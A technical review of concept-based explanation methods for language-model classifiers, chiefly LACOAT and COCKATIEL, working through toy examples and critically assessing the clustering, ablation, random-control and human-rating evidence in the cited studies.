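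Suppose the classifier predicts "negative" for a new review, "The ending left me cold". Integrated Gradients gives "cold" a score of 0.55, "left" 0.18, "ending" and [CLS] 0.10 each, "me" 0.05 and "the" 0.02. "Cold" accounts for more than half of the total of 1, so LACOAT keeps only that word. If its share had been 45%, LACOAT would have kept "left" as well.

Let the hidden representation of "cold" in the new review be (4, 2). With two clusters, the logistic regression needs only one score, here $h_1 - h_2$, which is positive for all three members of the disappointment cluster and negative for both members of the temperature cluster. This use of "cold" scores 2, which gives the disappointment cluster a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. LACOAT therefore explains the prediction by "cold" in the sense of "dull" and "flat".

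However, none of these steps checks whether the rest of the classifier distinguishes the two clusters. Suppose the later layers compute the logit for "negative" as $h_1 + h_2$. The "cold" of the new review then contributes 4 + 2 = 6, and the "cold" of the winter night contributes 1 + 5 = 6. The classifier would treat both uses alike, but LACOAT would still assign them to different clusters and present the difference as part of the explanation. Only an intervention such as ablation can reveal that the difference doesn't affect the prediction.

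### Published explanations

Yu and colleagues show how the explanation of a negative prediction changes across the layers of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. At layer 0, where the representations don't yet include context, the highest-scoring word belongs to a cluster of both positive and negative comparative and superlative adjectives. At layer 6, the cluster consists of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the highest-scoring token is [CLS], and its cluster contains the [CLS] tokens of similar training reviews. The explanation shows the sentences that five random members of the cluster come from. Yu and colleagues found the last layer the most informative and focused on it.

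The change looks gradual in the example but more sudden in the paper's counts. A cluster counted as mixed unless at least 90% of its tokens came from texts with the same label. Of RoBERTa's 400 clusters, 355 were mixed at layer 0 and 354 at layer 6. The number then fell to 259 at layer 8 and 48 at layer 9. These counts show that middle-layer clusters are generally weak indicators of the label. They don't directly contradict the example, because negative words also occur in positive reviews, so a cluster of negative words can count as mixed.

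In one example, BERT classified a negative sentence as positive, and the sentence's cluster contained both praise and criticism. Its comments on films included "manages to charm" and "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT found no clear relation between the sentences in the cluster. Yu and colleagues regard such a mixed cluster as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

They then used TextAttack, a tool that generates small edits to change a model's output, to replace "laughing" with "kidding". This corrected the prediction, and the new cluster contained only negative opinions. (The paper's appendix gives the new label as positive, but this seems to be a slip, since the main text describes the sentence as negative.) They suspect that BERT had not learned the meaning of "laughing stock". The edit was more informative than the mixed cluster because it identified a word that the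 mistake depended on, whereas the cluster only suggested that something was wrong. To judge how reliable that warning is, one would need to know how often mixed clusters accompany correct predictions, which one example can't show.

In another case, RoBERTa labelled a harmless comment as toxic. The comment used religious and cultural terms to express a positive emotion, but its cluster contained many insults and slurs. ChatGPT's summary of the cluster mentioned religion and culture as a common theme. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that the classifier had learned to associate religious content with toxicity because the two occurred together in the training data. This would be a serious fault, and word scores alone might have missed it because they don't show that the classifier groups a religious term with insults. One could test the hypothesis by replacing the religious terms with neutral ones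 and checking whether the label changes.

When the model and the dataset disagree, the dataset is sometimes wrong. One review in the sentiment data criticised a film but was labelled "positive". The classifier predicted "negative", and the cluster linked to that prediction consisted of other critical reviews. Yu and colleagues concluded that the label was wrong.

The naming step can also fail when the cluster itself is informative. A part-of-speech tagger labelled "deputy" as a noun in a sentence where it was an adjective. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the tagger had not separated the two. But ChatGPT described all the words as nouns, so a user who read only the summary would have taken it as support for the wrong label.

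LACOAT can also compare models. RoBERTa and its multilingual relative XLM-R gave the same correct label to the same input after training on identical data. XLM-R's cluster was large and varied, with many words from finance and economics, while RoBERTa's was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement. Yu and colleagues see this as a difference in how the models organise their knowledge, which is plausible. But it doesn't show that the models reached the label differently, because the clustering algorithm draws the boundaries separately for each model. If XLM-R's large cluster contained a tight group of measurement words, a higher number of clusters might have split it off, and the two explanations would look more alike.

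### Dependence on token attribution

LACOAT can only explain tokens that its attribution method selects. In the toy negation model, Integrated Gradients gave "good" a score of 0 in the review "not good", so LACOAT would look up a cluster for "not" and ignore "good", although the prediction depends on both words. Better clusters wouldn't correct this mistake. Yu and colleagues point out that any other attribution method could replace Integrated Gradients without changing the rest of the procedure, so LACOAT could benefit from better ones.

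The problem largely disappears in the last layer of a sentiment classifier, where there is little to select besides [CLS]. But the explanation then no longer points to any word in the review. It consists of training reviews that the classifier represents similarly, and the reader has to work out what they have in common or rely on ChatGPT. In lower layers, LACOAT can explain individual words and their uses, but it depends more on the attribution scores, and its clusters are less related to the label. This trade-off is weaker in part-of-speech tagging, because the model makes a prediction for each word and the last layer still has a separate representation for it.

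### The cost of clustering

Hierarchical clustering compares every representation with every other. With 200,000 representations, there are about 20 billion pairs, and storing an eight-byte distance for each takes 160 GB. Dalvi and colleagues put the total memory requirement at about 400 GB. A million representations would need 25 times as much memory. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that LACOAT cannot easily handle a corpus of that size, but argue that most tasks have much less training data. Their limits on rare and frequent words also reduce the number of representations. They found that the clusters were sparse and incoherent with fewer than 1,000 training texts.

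Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared two algorithms that need less computation. The leaders algorithm goes through the data once and groups each representation with an earlier one if the distance between them is below a threshold. It replaces each group with its average, so hierarchical clustering only has to cluster the averages. The result depends on the threshold and the order of the data.

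K-Means, the other algorithm, starts with a fixed number of provisional averages. It assigns each representation to the nearest average, recomputes the averages, and repeats until they stop changing. It never compares representations with each other, so its memory use grows in proportion to their number $N$ rather than $N^2$. For a million 768-dimensional BERT representations and 600 clusters, Hawasly and colleagues' formula gives about 11 GB, compared with 4 TB for the pairwise distances.

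The comparison of cluster quality used BERT models trained to predict linguistic tags. Alignment is the percentage of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag. Coverage is the percentage of tags that have at least one such cluster. The table gives the results for the last layer, where both algorithms clustered the same 222,000 to 245,000 word uses.

| Tags | Alignment, hierarchical | Alignment, K-Means | Coverage, hierarchical | Coverage, K-Means |
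|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Detailed syntactic categories | 67.2 | 70.5 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| Semantic tags | 46.8 | 58.8 | 50.7 | 59.7 |

K-Means did at least as well as hierarchical clustering on every measure. It could also process the full datasets, while hierarchical clustering could only run on a sample to stay within 500 GB of memory. Using more data raised the coverage of part-of-speech tags by 8% on average in the last layer of the BERT models.

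These results are encouraging, but they don't test LACOAT's most important requirement, that it separate different uses of a word even when they have the same part-of-speech tag. The family name "Trump" and the "Trump" in "Trump Tower" are both proper nouns, so a clustering that mixed them up would score just as well in the part-of-speech comparison.

According to *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), K-Means also assumes that clusters are nearly spherical and similar in size, while hierarchical clustering makes no assumptions about their shape. Yu and colleagues raise the same concern about shape, and extend it to the leaders algorithm because it uses a fixed threshold. If Dalvi and colleagues are right that BERT's clusters are irregular, K-Means may split some of them or join parts of different ones.

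The assumption about size can matter too. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) studied how to build a vocabulary from unlabelled data in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Methods that merge small clusters into larger ones recovered the words better than K-Means in all three languages tested. K-Means may be at less of a disadvantage in LACOAT, because the limit of 20 occurrences per word removes much of the difference between common and rare words. But concepts still differ in size, since there may be hundreds of words for people and only a few for units of measurement.

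*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer alternative that learns the clusters with a small neural network. An encoder maps each hidden representation into a new space and replaces it with the nearest entry from a learned list, called a codebook. A decoder then reconstructs the original representation from that entry, and training adjusts the encoder, decoder and codebook to minimize the reconstruction error. All word uses with the same entry form one concept. Because the network processes the data in small batches, its memory requirement hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

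They measured running time and memory use on film reviews with Qwen, a generative model. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 representations, used 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed beyond that. For 500,000 representations, K-Means took about seven minutes and 17.5 GB, and the codebook took about nine minutes and 2.5 GB. The times are not strictly comparable, because hierarchical clustering ran on ordinary processors and the other two methods on graphics processors.

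They also removed each method's concepts from the representation that determines the label and measured the change in the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With RoBERTa, the three methods' effects were within 0.02 of each other on all three datasets. With the generative models Llama 2 and Qwen, the codebook had the largest effect in five of six comparisons. On toxic comments with Llama 2, the codebook changed confidence by 0.123, hierarchical clustering by 0.080 and K-Means by 0.050. By this measure, methods that need less computation seem to lose little for a classifier like RoBERTa, but the choice of method seems to matter more for generative models.

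## What the tests of LACOAT show

Selected examples can show what LACOAT can reveal, but not how often its explanations are useful or correct. Yu and colleagues therefore asked people to rate explanations and measured the accuracy of LACOAT's individual modules. They also removed clusters from a model's representations to see whether the model's predictions changed.

### Ratings by annotators

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 correct and 22 wrong. (An appendix gives the number as 100, but the published counts add up to 50.) The annotators saw the text, the prediction, the cluster from the last layer and ChatGPT's summary of the cluster. Yu and colleagues combined the annotators' answers, and the table shows how many explanations got a favourable answer to each question.

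| Question | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the text? | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Does the cluster help explain the prediction? | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Does the summary help explain the prediction? | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Does the summary describe the cluster accurately? | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 17 | 6 | 23 |

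Annotators found most of the clusters helpful but fewer than half of the summaries accurate. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT's summaries mostly reported no relation between the text and the cluster. Yu and colleagues write that most annotators considered this a hindrance, but they count 19 of these 22 summaries as neutral and two as hindrances. They suggest improving the prompt or combining summaries from several language models, since the wording of a prompt and the order of the material can affect what a model writes.

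The high ratings for the clusters are harder to interpret. Most last-layer clusters contain texts with only one label. An annotator who knows that the classifier predicted "positive" and then sees five positive reviews will probably find them related and helpful, whichever positive cluster they came from. The study did not collect ratings for randomly chosen clusters with the same label, which would have shown how much LACOAT's choice of cluster adds. Even with that comparison, the ratings would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against treating as evidence of faithfulness.

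In a second study, four annotators compared LACOAT with Integrated Gradients and with COCKATIEL, which splits a classifier's last layer into additive parts. For each of 100 predictions, they rated each method from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful), with ties allowed. On the averaged ratings, LACOAT was rated at least as useful as both other methods in 89% of cases. For individual annotators, the figure ranged from 72% to 87%.

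Ties make these percentages look more impressive than they are. If an annotator picked all three ratings at random, LACOAT would tie with or beat both rivals in 14 out of 27 cases, or 52%, and so would each of the rivals. The actual percentages are still well above that, so the annotators did seem to prefer LACOAT. But they saw its explanations for three layers and each rival's for only one. Yu and colleagues wanted to show every method at its best, and Integrated Gradients would have highlighted only [CLS] in the last layer. This is reasonable, but the preference for LACOAT could come from the extra layers as much as from the concepts.

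### How accurately the modules work

The mapper is a logistic regression that assigns representations to clusters. Yu and colleagues trained it on 90% of the clustered representations and tested whether it assigned the other 10% to their original clusters. It was almost perfect in the lowest layers of BERT. In the last layer, its accuracy was 84.19% for part-of-speech tagging and 68.24% for sentiment. For sentiment with XLM-R, accuracy was only 55.3%.

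Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to last-layer representations lying closer together, which makes several clusters plausible matches. The correct cluster was among the mapper's top five choices 99.05% of the time for tagging and 94.24% for sentiment with BERT. However, users normally see only the top choice, and for sentiment this is the wrong cluster almost a third of the time. Users may often not notice the mistake, because a neighbouring cluster probably has the same label. But they already know the label, and LACOAT is supposed to add the finer distinctions between clusters.

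The mapper results for natural language inference are unreliable. For one layer of RoBERTa, the table lists 96.99% for the top choice and 87.21% for the top two, but the second figure can't be lower than the first because the top two include the top choice. Many of the table's figures are identical to those for toxic comments, probably because of a copying error.

Another test checked how often the highest-scoring token belonged to a cluster with the predicted label. In the last layer of the three BERT-style sentiment classifiers, this happened more than 99% of the time. The highest-scoring token there is [CLS], from which the classifier computes the label, so any method that picked [CLS] would do equally well. Yu and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the attribution step works.

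The results for Llama 2 were weaker, at 71% for sentiment and 44% for toxic comments. Yu and colleagues point out that a generative model doesn't always output one of the permitted labels, and that Llama 2's safety filter blocked many of the toxic comments.

For natural language inference, none of BERT's 400 last-layer clusters had a single label for at least 90% of their tokens, compared with 58% of XLM-R's clusters. Yet BERT was almost as accurate as XLM-R (84.00% against 84.54%), so its last layer must contain most of the information needed for the label, even though the clusters don't show it. This counts against Yu and colleagues' suspicion that the task was too complex for BERT to capture.

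### Removing a cluster

Only one of the tests intervenes in the model. Yu and colleagues averaged all the training representations in a cluster and subtracted this average, $\mu_k$, from the last-layer [CLS] representation of a new text:

$$h' = h_{\text{[CLS]}} - \mu_k$$

They then used the output layer to compute the label from $h'$. As a control, they instead subtracted a random vector of the same length and averaged the results over five such vectors. The table gives the results for RoBERTa in percent.

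| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the cluster | Labels changed | Accuracy, random vector | Labels changed, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31 | 55.91 | 43.98 | 96.09 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | 91.55 | 51.78 | 46.44 | 91.93 | 0.13 |
| Natural language inference | 87.69 | 82.08 | 8.83 | 88.12 | 0.55 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the clusters are faithful to the predictions. The results do show that the subtracted vectors matter to the output layer, but the paper does not discuss another possible explanation. In RoBERTa's last layer, one label dominates 95% of the sentiment clusters and 99% of the toxicity clusters. The average of a cluster of positive reviews therefore contains whatever the classifier uses to recognise positive reviews in general. Subtracting it may change the label even if the classifier ignores everything that distinguishes this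 cluster from other positive ones.

Suppose a last layer has only two dimensions. The first represents sentiment, and the second represents the subject, with positive values for acting and negative ones for the plot. The average representation is (4, 2) for reviews that praise the acting and (4, −2) for reviews that praise the plot. The classifier predicts "positive" if $h_1 - 0.5$ is above zero, so the subject doesn't affect the label. A new review that praises the acting has the representation (4.3, 2.1).

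| Vector subtracted | Representation afterwards | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.3, 2.1) | 3.8 | positive |
| Average for praise of the acting, (4, 2) | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | negative |
| Average for praise of the plot, (4, −2) | (0.3, 4.1) | −0.2 | negative |
| Average of all positive reviews, (4, 0) | (0.3, 2.1) | −0.2 | negative |

Subtracting the average for praise of the acting changes the label. By Yu and colleagues' standard, this would count as evidence that the classifier used this concept, but subtracting the average for praise of the plot has exactly the same effect.

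The toy model also suggests why the accuracies on the two binary tasks fell to near 50%. A review that criticises the acting might have the representation (−4.2, 2.1), in a cluster with the average (−4, 2). Subtracting the average leaves (−0.2, 0.1), which the classifier still labels "negative". A typical representation ends up similarly close to zero, so the classifier gives nearly every text the same label. If the two labels are about equally common, about half of the predictions change and accuracy falls to about 50%, much as it did for RoBERTa.

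However, this explanation doesn't fit natural language inference. One label dominates 82% of RoBERTa's clusters there too, so removing them should have changed far more labels than the 8.83% it did. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, because the model has to relate two sentences. They also acknowledge that LACOAT's explanations are sometimes uninformative for such tasks, and suggest using the hierarchy of clusters, not just a flat list. The 8.83% result shows that subtracting the average of a cluster dominated by one label doesn't always erase that label, so the binary results need a direct test.

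One such test would subtract the average of another cluster with the same label, and a second would subtract the average of all texts with that label. If subtracting the average of LACOAT's cluster changed many more labels than either of these, the cluster's particular content would matter. A more precise test would subtract only the difference between the cluster's average and the average for the label. In the toy model, this difference is (0, 2) for praise of the acting, and subtracting it leaves the score at 3.8, which correctly shows that the subject does not affect the score. Yu and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

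### What a random control can show

The random vectors in the LACOAT test would have had little effect on almost any classifier. RoBERTa's representations have 768 dimensions, and the component of a random unit vector along any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. A random vector therefore shifts the score about 4% as much as a vector of the same length along the direction the classifier uses.

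*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of when models decline to answer, considers random directions suitable for a control because their cosine similarity with the direction under study is close to zero (within about 0.02 in one model). Such a control can rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would have the same effect, but it cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it, such as the label.

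The same limitation applies when there are more comparisons. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured how much removing a direction reduces the separation between texts with and without a concept. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average. Removing a random direction reduced it only by the amount expected by chance, which is one divided by the number of dimensions. A direction that mixed the concept with several others could also have reduced the separation far more than random directions did.

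Random directions are a more demanding control when an experiment removes many of them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reanalyzed the erasure of grammatical information from BERT and found that removing 41 random directions barely affected word prediction, while removing 779 lowered accuracy to 4.67%. LACOAT subtracts a single vector, so its random control is close to the low end of this range, where removal does little harm.

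Other studies use stricter designs. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) removes a direction learned from shuffled labels, which controls for both the learning procedure and the removal. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that model physical systems, compares each concept's feature with ten others that have a similar average activation and vector length but are not aligned with the concept. For LACOAT, the closest equivalent would be other clusters with the same label and average vectors of similar length.

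Elazar and colleagues used another control in their original erasure experiments on BERT. After erasing a property, they supplied its correct value as an extra input and retrained the output layer to use it. If accuracy doesn't return to its original level, the erasure must have removed other information as well. When they erased grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 73.78%, compared with 94.12% before the erasure. This control wouldn't help with LACOAT, because the extra input would be the cluster's number, which would reveal the label when one label dominates the cluster.

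The direction that an experiment removes can, like TCAV's concept vectors, contain more than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found this even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept.

Whether a test removes or adds a concept can also affect the result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 features both by ablating them and by injecting them where they were inactive. Ablation supported 183 features. Injection supported 162 of those and 100 of the other 222. The paper points out that the two interventions test different claims. A model may respond to adding a feature even if removing it has no effect.

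### Defining ablation and checking the measures

Subtracting an average is only one way to remove a concept. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, represent every concept by an activation function $a(h)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present in a representation. They define ablation as the smallest change to $h$ that brings the activation to zero:

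$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(h') = 0$$

For a direction $v$ of length one, the activation is $v \cdot h$, and the smallest change is the usual projection, which subtracts $(v \cdot h)\,v$. A sparse autoencoder feature is active only when $v \cdot h + b$ is above zero, so the smallest change subtracts $(v \cdot h + b)\,v$ if the feature is active and nothing otherwise.

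Unlike LACOAT's subtraction, this definition adjusts the size of the change to how much of the concept the text contains. In the toy model, suppose a mildly positive review has the representation (1, 0.5). Projecting out the direction of (4, 2) leaves (0, 0), while subtracting the full average would leave (−3, −1.5), as if the review were strongly negative. But the definition doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right direction. Projecting out the direction of (4, 2) from the review at (4.3, 2.1) leaves (0.02, −0.04), and the label still changes to "negative" because that direction contains sentiment as well as subject.

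Li and colleagues also tested the measures of faithfulness themselves. They combined two interventions, ablating the concept and shifting the representation slightly in the concept's direction, with four ways to measure the effect: the change in the training loss, in the whole output distribution, in the logit of the predicted token and in the logit of the correct token. They left out one of the eight combinations because it was too slow to compute, and applied the others to 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small generative model. Half of the concepts were single neurons and half were sparse autoencoder features.

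Each measure first had to score at least 0.9 on two checks, one for whether it gives similar results when repeated and one for whether it gives similar results on different subsets of the data. Only one faithfulness measure failed, the one that measured the change in loss after a tiny perturbation. A common measure of how understandable a concept is failed the repetition check. It has a language model describe the concept and then predict the concept's activations from that description, so the score depends partly on randomness in the model's output.

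They also found that the correlation between different faithfulness measures averaged about 0.5, and was higher when two measures used the same intervention or measured the same kind of output change. Correlations between faithfulness and readability were only 0.0 to 0.3. A concept that people find easy to understand therefore does not necessarily affect the model much, which is another reason not to treat the annotators' ratings of LACOAT as evidence of faithfulness.

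A measure can pass these checks without being valid. Subtracting the same cluster average from the same texts twice would change the same labels both times, so the LACOAT test would pass the repetition check whether or not it isolates a concept. The measures agree only moderately, which is also a reason to report more than one.

Li and colleagues used their measures to compare types of concept. A TCAV concept scored higher than sparse autoencoder features, which scored higher than neurons. But the TCAV result came from a single concept, learned from harmful questions, while the other two results were averages over 100 concepts. They acknowledge that they worked mainly on one layer of a model with only 70 million parameters.

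### The same approach for program code

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, adapted LACOAT to models trained on program code. Word scores are particularly ambiguous in code because a symbol such as "<" can compare two numbers, enclose a data type or open a block of PHP. The team grouped token representations into 350 clusters with K-Means and linked important tokens to these clusters as LACOAT does. For the user study, they applied this method to CodeBERT, which they had trained to identify the programming language of a code snippet.

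Three researchers with programming experience judged pairs of tokens and clusters. They considered the highest-scoring token sufficient to indicate the language in 24.3% of cases and found the cluster helpful in 48.6%. In 37.0% of all cases, the token was insufficient but the cluster helped, and Sharma and colleagues highlight this as an improvement of 37 percentage points. That leaves 38.7% of cases in which neither was enough.

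The annotators also saw a language model's explanation of each cluster, and the prompt for these explanations probably made the clusters look more helpful. It named the programming language and asked whether and why the cluster helped to predict that language. Yu and colleagues had withheld the label from ChatGPT to avoid this kind of bias. The study also had no control, such as a random cluster from the same language. It therefore shows that people liked having the additional information, but not that CodeBERT used the clusters.

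To test whether the clusters are stable, Sharma and colleagues rewrote the code in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as renaming variables or reordering statements, and clustered it again. They matched each old cluster $c_i$ with a new cluster $c'_i$ and computed a sensitivity index:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{|c_i \cap c'_i|}{|c_i \cup c'_i|}$$

The fraction is the number of tokens the two clusters share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The index is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if no matched clusters share a token. Two clusters of 100 tokens each, with 81 in common, would give an index of 0.32. Renaming variables also gave 0.32, and reordering statements gave 0.47, the highest value for any rewriting of the code.

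Sharma and colleagues report an average of 0.288 and describe the clusters as robust. But this average includes three comparisons with retrained versions of the model, and two of those comparisons had an index of exactly zero. Those zeros are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that training CodeBERT to identify languages reduced the share of clusters with a common string of letters from 21.7% to 3.4%. The average for the eleven changes to the code alone is 0.312. It is unclear whether that is low, because K-Means can produce different clusters from the same data when it starts from different provisional averages, and the paper doesn't report an index for rerunning it on unchanged data.

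Sharma and colleagues also tried to explain how CodeBERT detects code that won't compile. The attribution scores were unstable on this task, so the method had no reliable set of tokens to link to clusters.

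## COCKATIEL: splitting a classifier's last layer into additive parts

COCKATIEL describes a text as a sum of concepts and gives the amount of each. LACOAT instead assigns each representation to a single cluster, so a review that praises both the acting and the plot has to go in one group or another. Yu and colleagues' annotators compared the two methods. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) adapted COCKATIEL from CRAFT, which explains image classifiers.

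### Factoring the activations

The method starts with texts that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "positive". It cuts them into excerpts, runs each excerpt through the model and records the activations of the last layer before the output layer. These form a matrix $A$ with one row per excerpt and one column per activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

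$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The expression sums the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and $UW^{\top}$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations. Each row of $U$ holds the coefficients for one excerpt, which give the amount of each concept in it. The user chooses the number of concepts.

Since no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative entries, so it might describe an excerpt as three parts of one concept minus two parts of another, which is hard to put into words. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares PCA with NMF on image classifiers. PCA reconstructed the activations more accurately, but NMF produced concepts that were easier to interpret and changed less from one subset of the data to another.

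Suppose the layer has three activations and the factorisation gives two concepts: praise of the acting, (2, 1, 0), and praise of the plot, (0, 1, 2).

| Excerpt | Activations | Acting | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb performances all round" | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "The story is very clever" | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| "Well acted and cleverly plotted" | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The third row, for example, is (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). The factorisation is exact here, but on real data it leaves some error.

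### Scoring a concept

Suppose the output layer computes the score for "positive" as $a_1 + a_2 - 2$ and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The third excerpt scores 2. Setting its acting coefficient to zero leaves the activations (0, 1, 2) and a score of −1, so the label changes. Setting its plot coefficient to zero instead leaves (2, 1, 0) and a score of 1, so the label stays the same.

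COCKATIEL's importance score uses partial deletions as well as complete ones. It multiplies each coefficient by its own random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and recomputes the output $Y$. It does this many times and calculates the total Sobol index of each concept:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

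$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the output's variance when only concept $i$ changes, averaged over many settings of the others. Dividing by the total variance gives the share of output variance that depends on concept $i$, alone or in combination with others.

For the third excerpt, the output is $3M_1 + M_2 - 2$. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the acting concept contributes 9/12 to the output's variance and the plot concept contributes 1/12. The indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1.

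Total Sobol indices can add up to more than 1 when concepts interact. If the output were $M_1M_2$, for example, each concept would have an index of 4/7, because the variance from their interaction counts towards both. ConceptSHAP would divide the interaction's contribution between them. Interactions matter less for COCKATIEL than for a method applied to earlier layers, because only the output layer follows. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the coefficients, and concepts interact only if $Y$ is a probability computed with softmax.

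The index has no sign, which is a more practical drawback. If the plot concept lowered the score by 1 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.1. A concept found in positive reviews could be a common type of complaint that counts against the label, and you couldn't tell this from the importance score alone.

### From concepts back to words

To connect a concept to words, COCKATIEL deletes each word in turn and measures how much the concept's coefficient falls:

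$$\phi(k, i, j) = U_i^k - \tilde{U}_{i-j}^k$$

Here $U_i^k$ is the coefficient of concept $k$ in excerpt $i$, and $\tilde{U}_{i-j}^k$ is the coefficient without word $j$. The concepts stay fixed, and the method recomputes how much of each the shortened excerpt contains. It can also delete whole clauses instead of single words. The method is a form of token attribution that needs no gradients and explains a concept's coefficient instead of the label.

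In the toy example, suppose deleting "acted" from the third excerpt changes the activations to (0.4, 1.2, 2). This equals 0.2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2), so the acting coefficient falls from 1 to 0.2 and the plot coefficient stays at 1. "Acted" therefore scores 0.8 for the acting concept and 0 for the plot concept.

The published formula, however, fits each concept separately. Because both concepts use the second activation, deleting "acted" lowers the best coefficient for the plot concept alone from 1.2 to 1.04, so "acted" would also get a score of 0.16 for the plot. As long as the overlap is small, this error doesn't change the colours in Jourdan and colleagues' illustrations, which assign each word to its highest-scoring concept.

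A person then reads the highlighted words and names the concept. For positive film reviews, Jourdan and colleagues called the three most important concepts "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and a good comedy or family film. For negative reviews, they found concepts for the worst film, a middling film and a boring or stupid one. They acknowledge that another reader might choose different names, and suggest using topic models to name concepts more objectively. Some of the names, such as "the worst movie", add little information beyond the review's positive or negative label.

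### Excerpt length and the number of concepts

NMF doesn't always have a unique solution, and the length of the excerpts can affect which solutions are possible. Suppose the toy data consisted of three whole reviews that each praised both the acting and the plot, with activations (4, 3, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2). The two original concepts reproduce all three exactly. Using the first two reviews' activations as the concepts fits the data equally well, since a third of each adds up to (2, 2, 2), but each of these concepts mixes acting and plot.

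For the same classifier and the same review at (2, 2, 2), the Sobol indices would be 0.66 and 0.34 with the mixed pair but 0.9 and 0.1 with the original pair. A short excerpt about acting alone, such as the one at (4, 2, 0), would rule out the mixed pair, because adding positive multiples of (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) never gives a zero in third place.

This supports Jourdan and colleagues' advice that an excerpt should be long enough to express an idea but short enough to contain only one. They tried whole texts, sentences and clauses. For beer reviews, they used sentences of at least six words because shorter ones contained too little information. They chose these settings by trial and acknowledge that others may suit other tasks better.

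The number of concepts can also affect conclusions about the model. Jourdan and colleagues compared RoBERTa with an LSTM, an older and simpler type of network, on film reviews. Three concepts per class dominated the importance scores for RoBERTa, but only one did for the LSTM, and they concluded that the LSTM represented the task in a more basic way. This may be true, but their examples use 20 concepts for RoBERTa and five for the LSTM. With only five, NMF may have merged several kinds of praise into one concept.

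### Matching concepts to parts of beer reviews

To test whether the concepts resemble human ones, Jourdan and colleagues used a collection of beer reviews and trained RoBERTa to predict whether a review's overall rating was positive. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked the passages about four aspects of the beer (appearance, aroma, palate and taste), but the classifier didn't see these annotations. The test measured how well the passages COCKATIEL highlighted for a concept matched those the annotators had marked for an aspect. Precision is the percentage of highlighted text that the annotators had marked, recall is the percentage of marked text that was highlighted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

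The strongest baseline was ConRAT, a model designed to explain its own predictions (Antognini and Faltings, 2021, *Rationalization through Concepts*). It extracts several fixed-length passages from a review, selects which to use, and computes the label from a weighted sum of their contributions. Its concepts are therefore pieces of text rather than patterns in the hidden representations. ConRAT also learns only from the overall rating, but extra terms in its training objective encourage the passages to differ.

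| Aspect | COCKATIEL precision | COCKATIEL recall | COCKATIEL F1 | ConRAT precision | ConRAT recall | ConRAT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 67.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 34.1 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 24.8 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 36.1 | 73.3 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Average | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

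With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL had an average F1 of 47.0, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT. This advantage came from recall. ConRAT had higher average precision, although Jourdan and colleagues write that COCKATIEL outperformed the other methods in precision, recall and F1.

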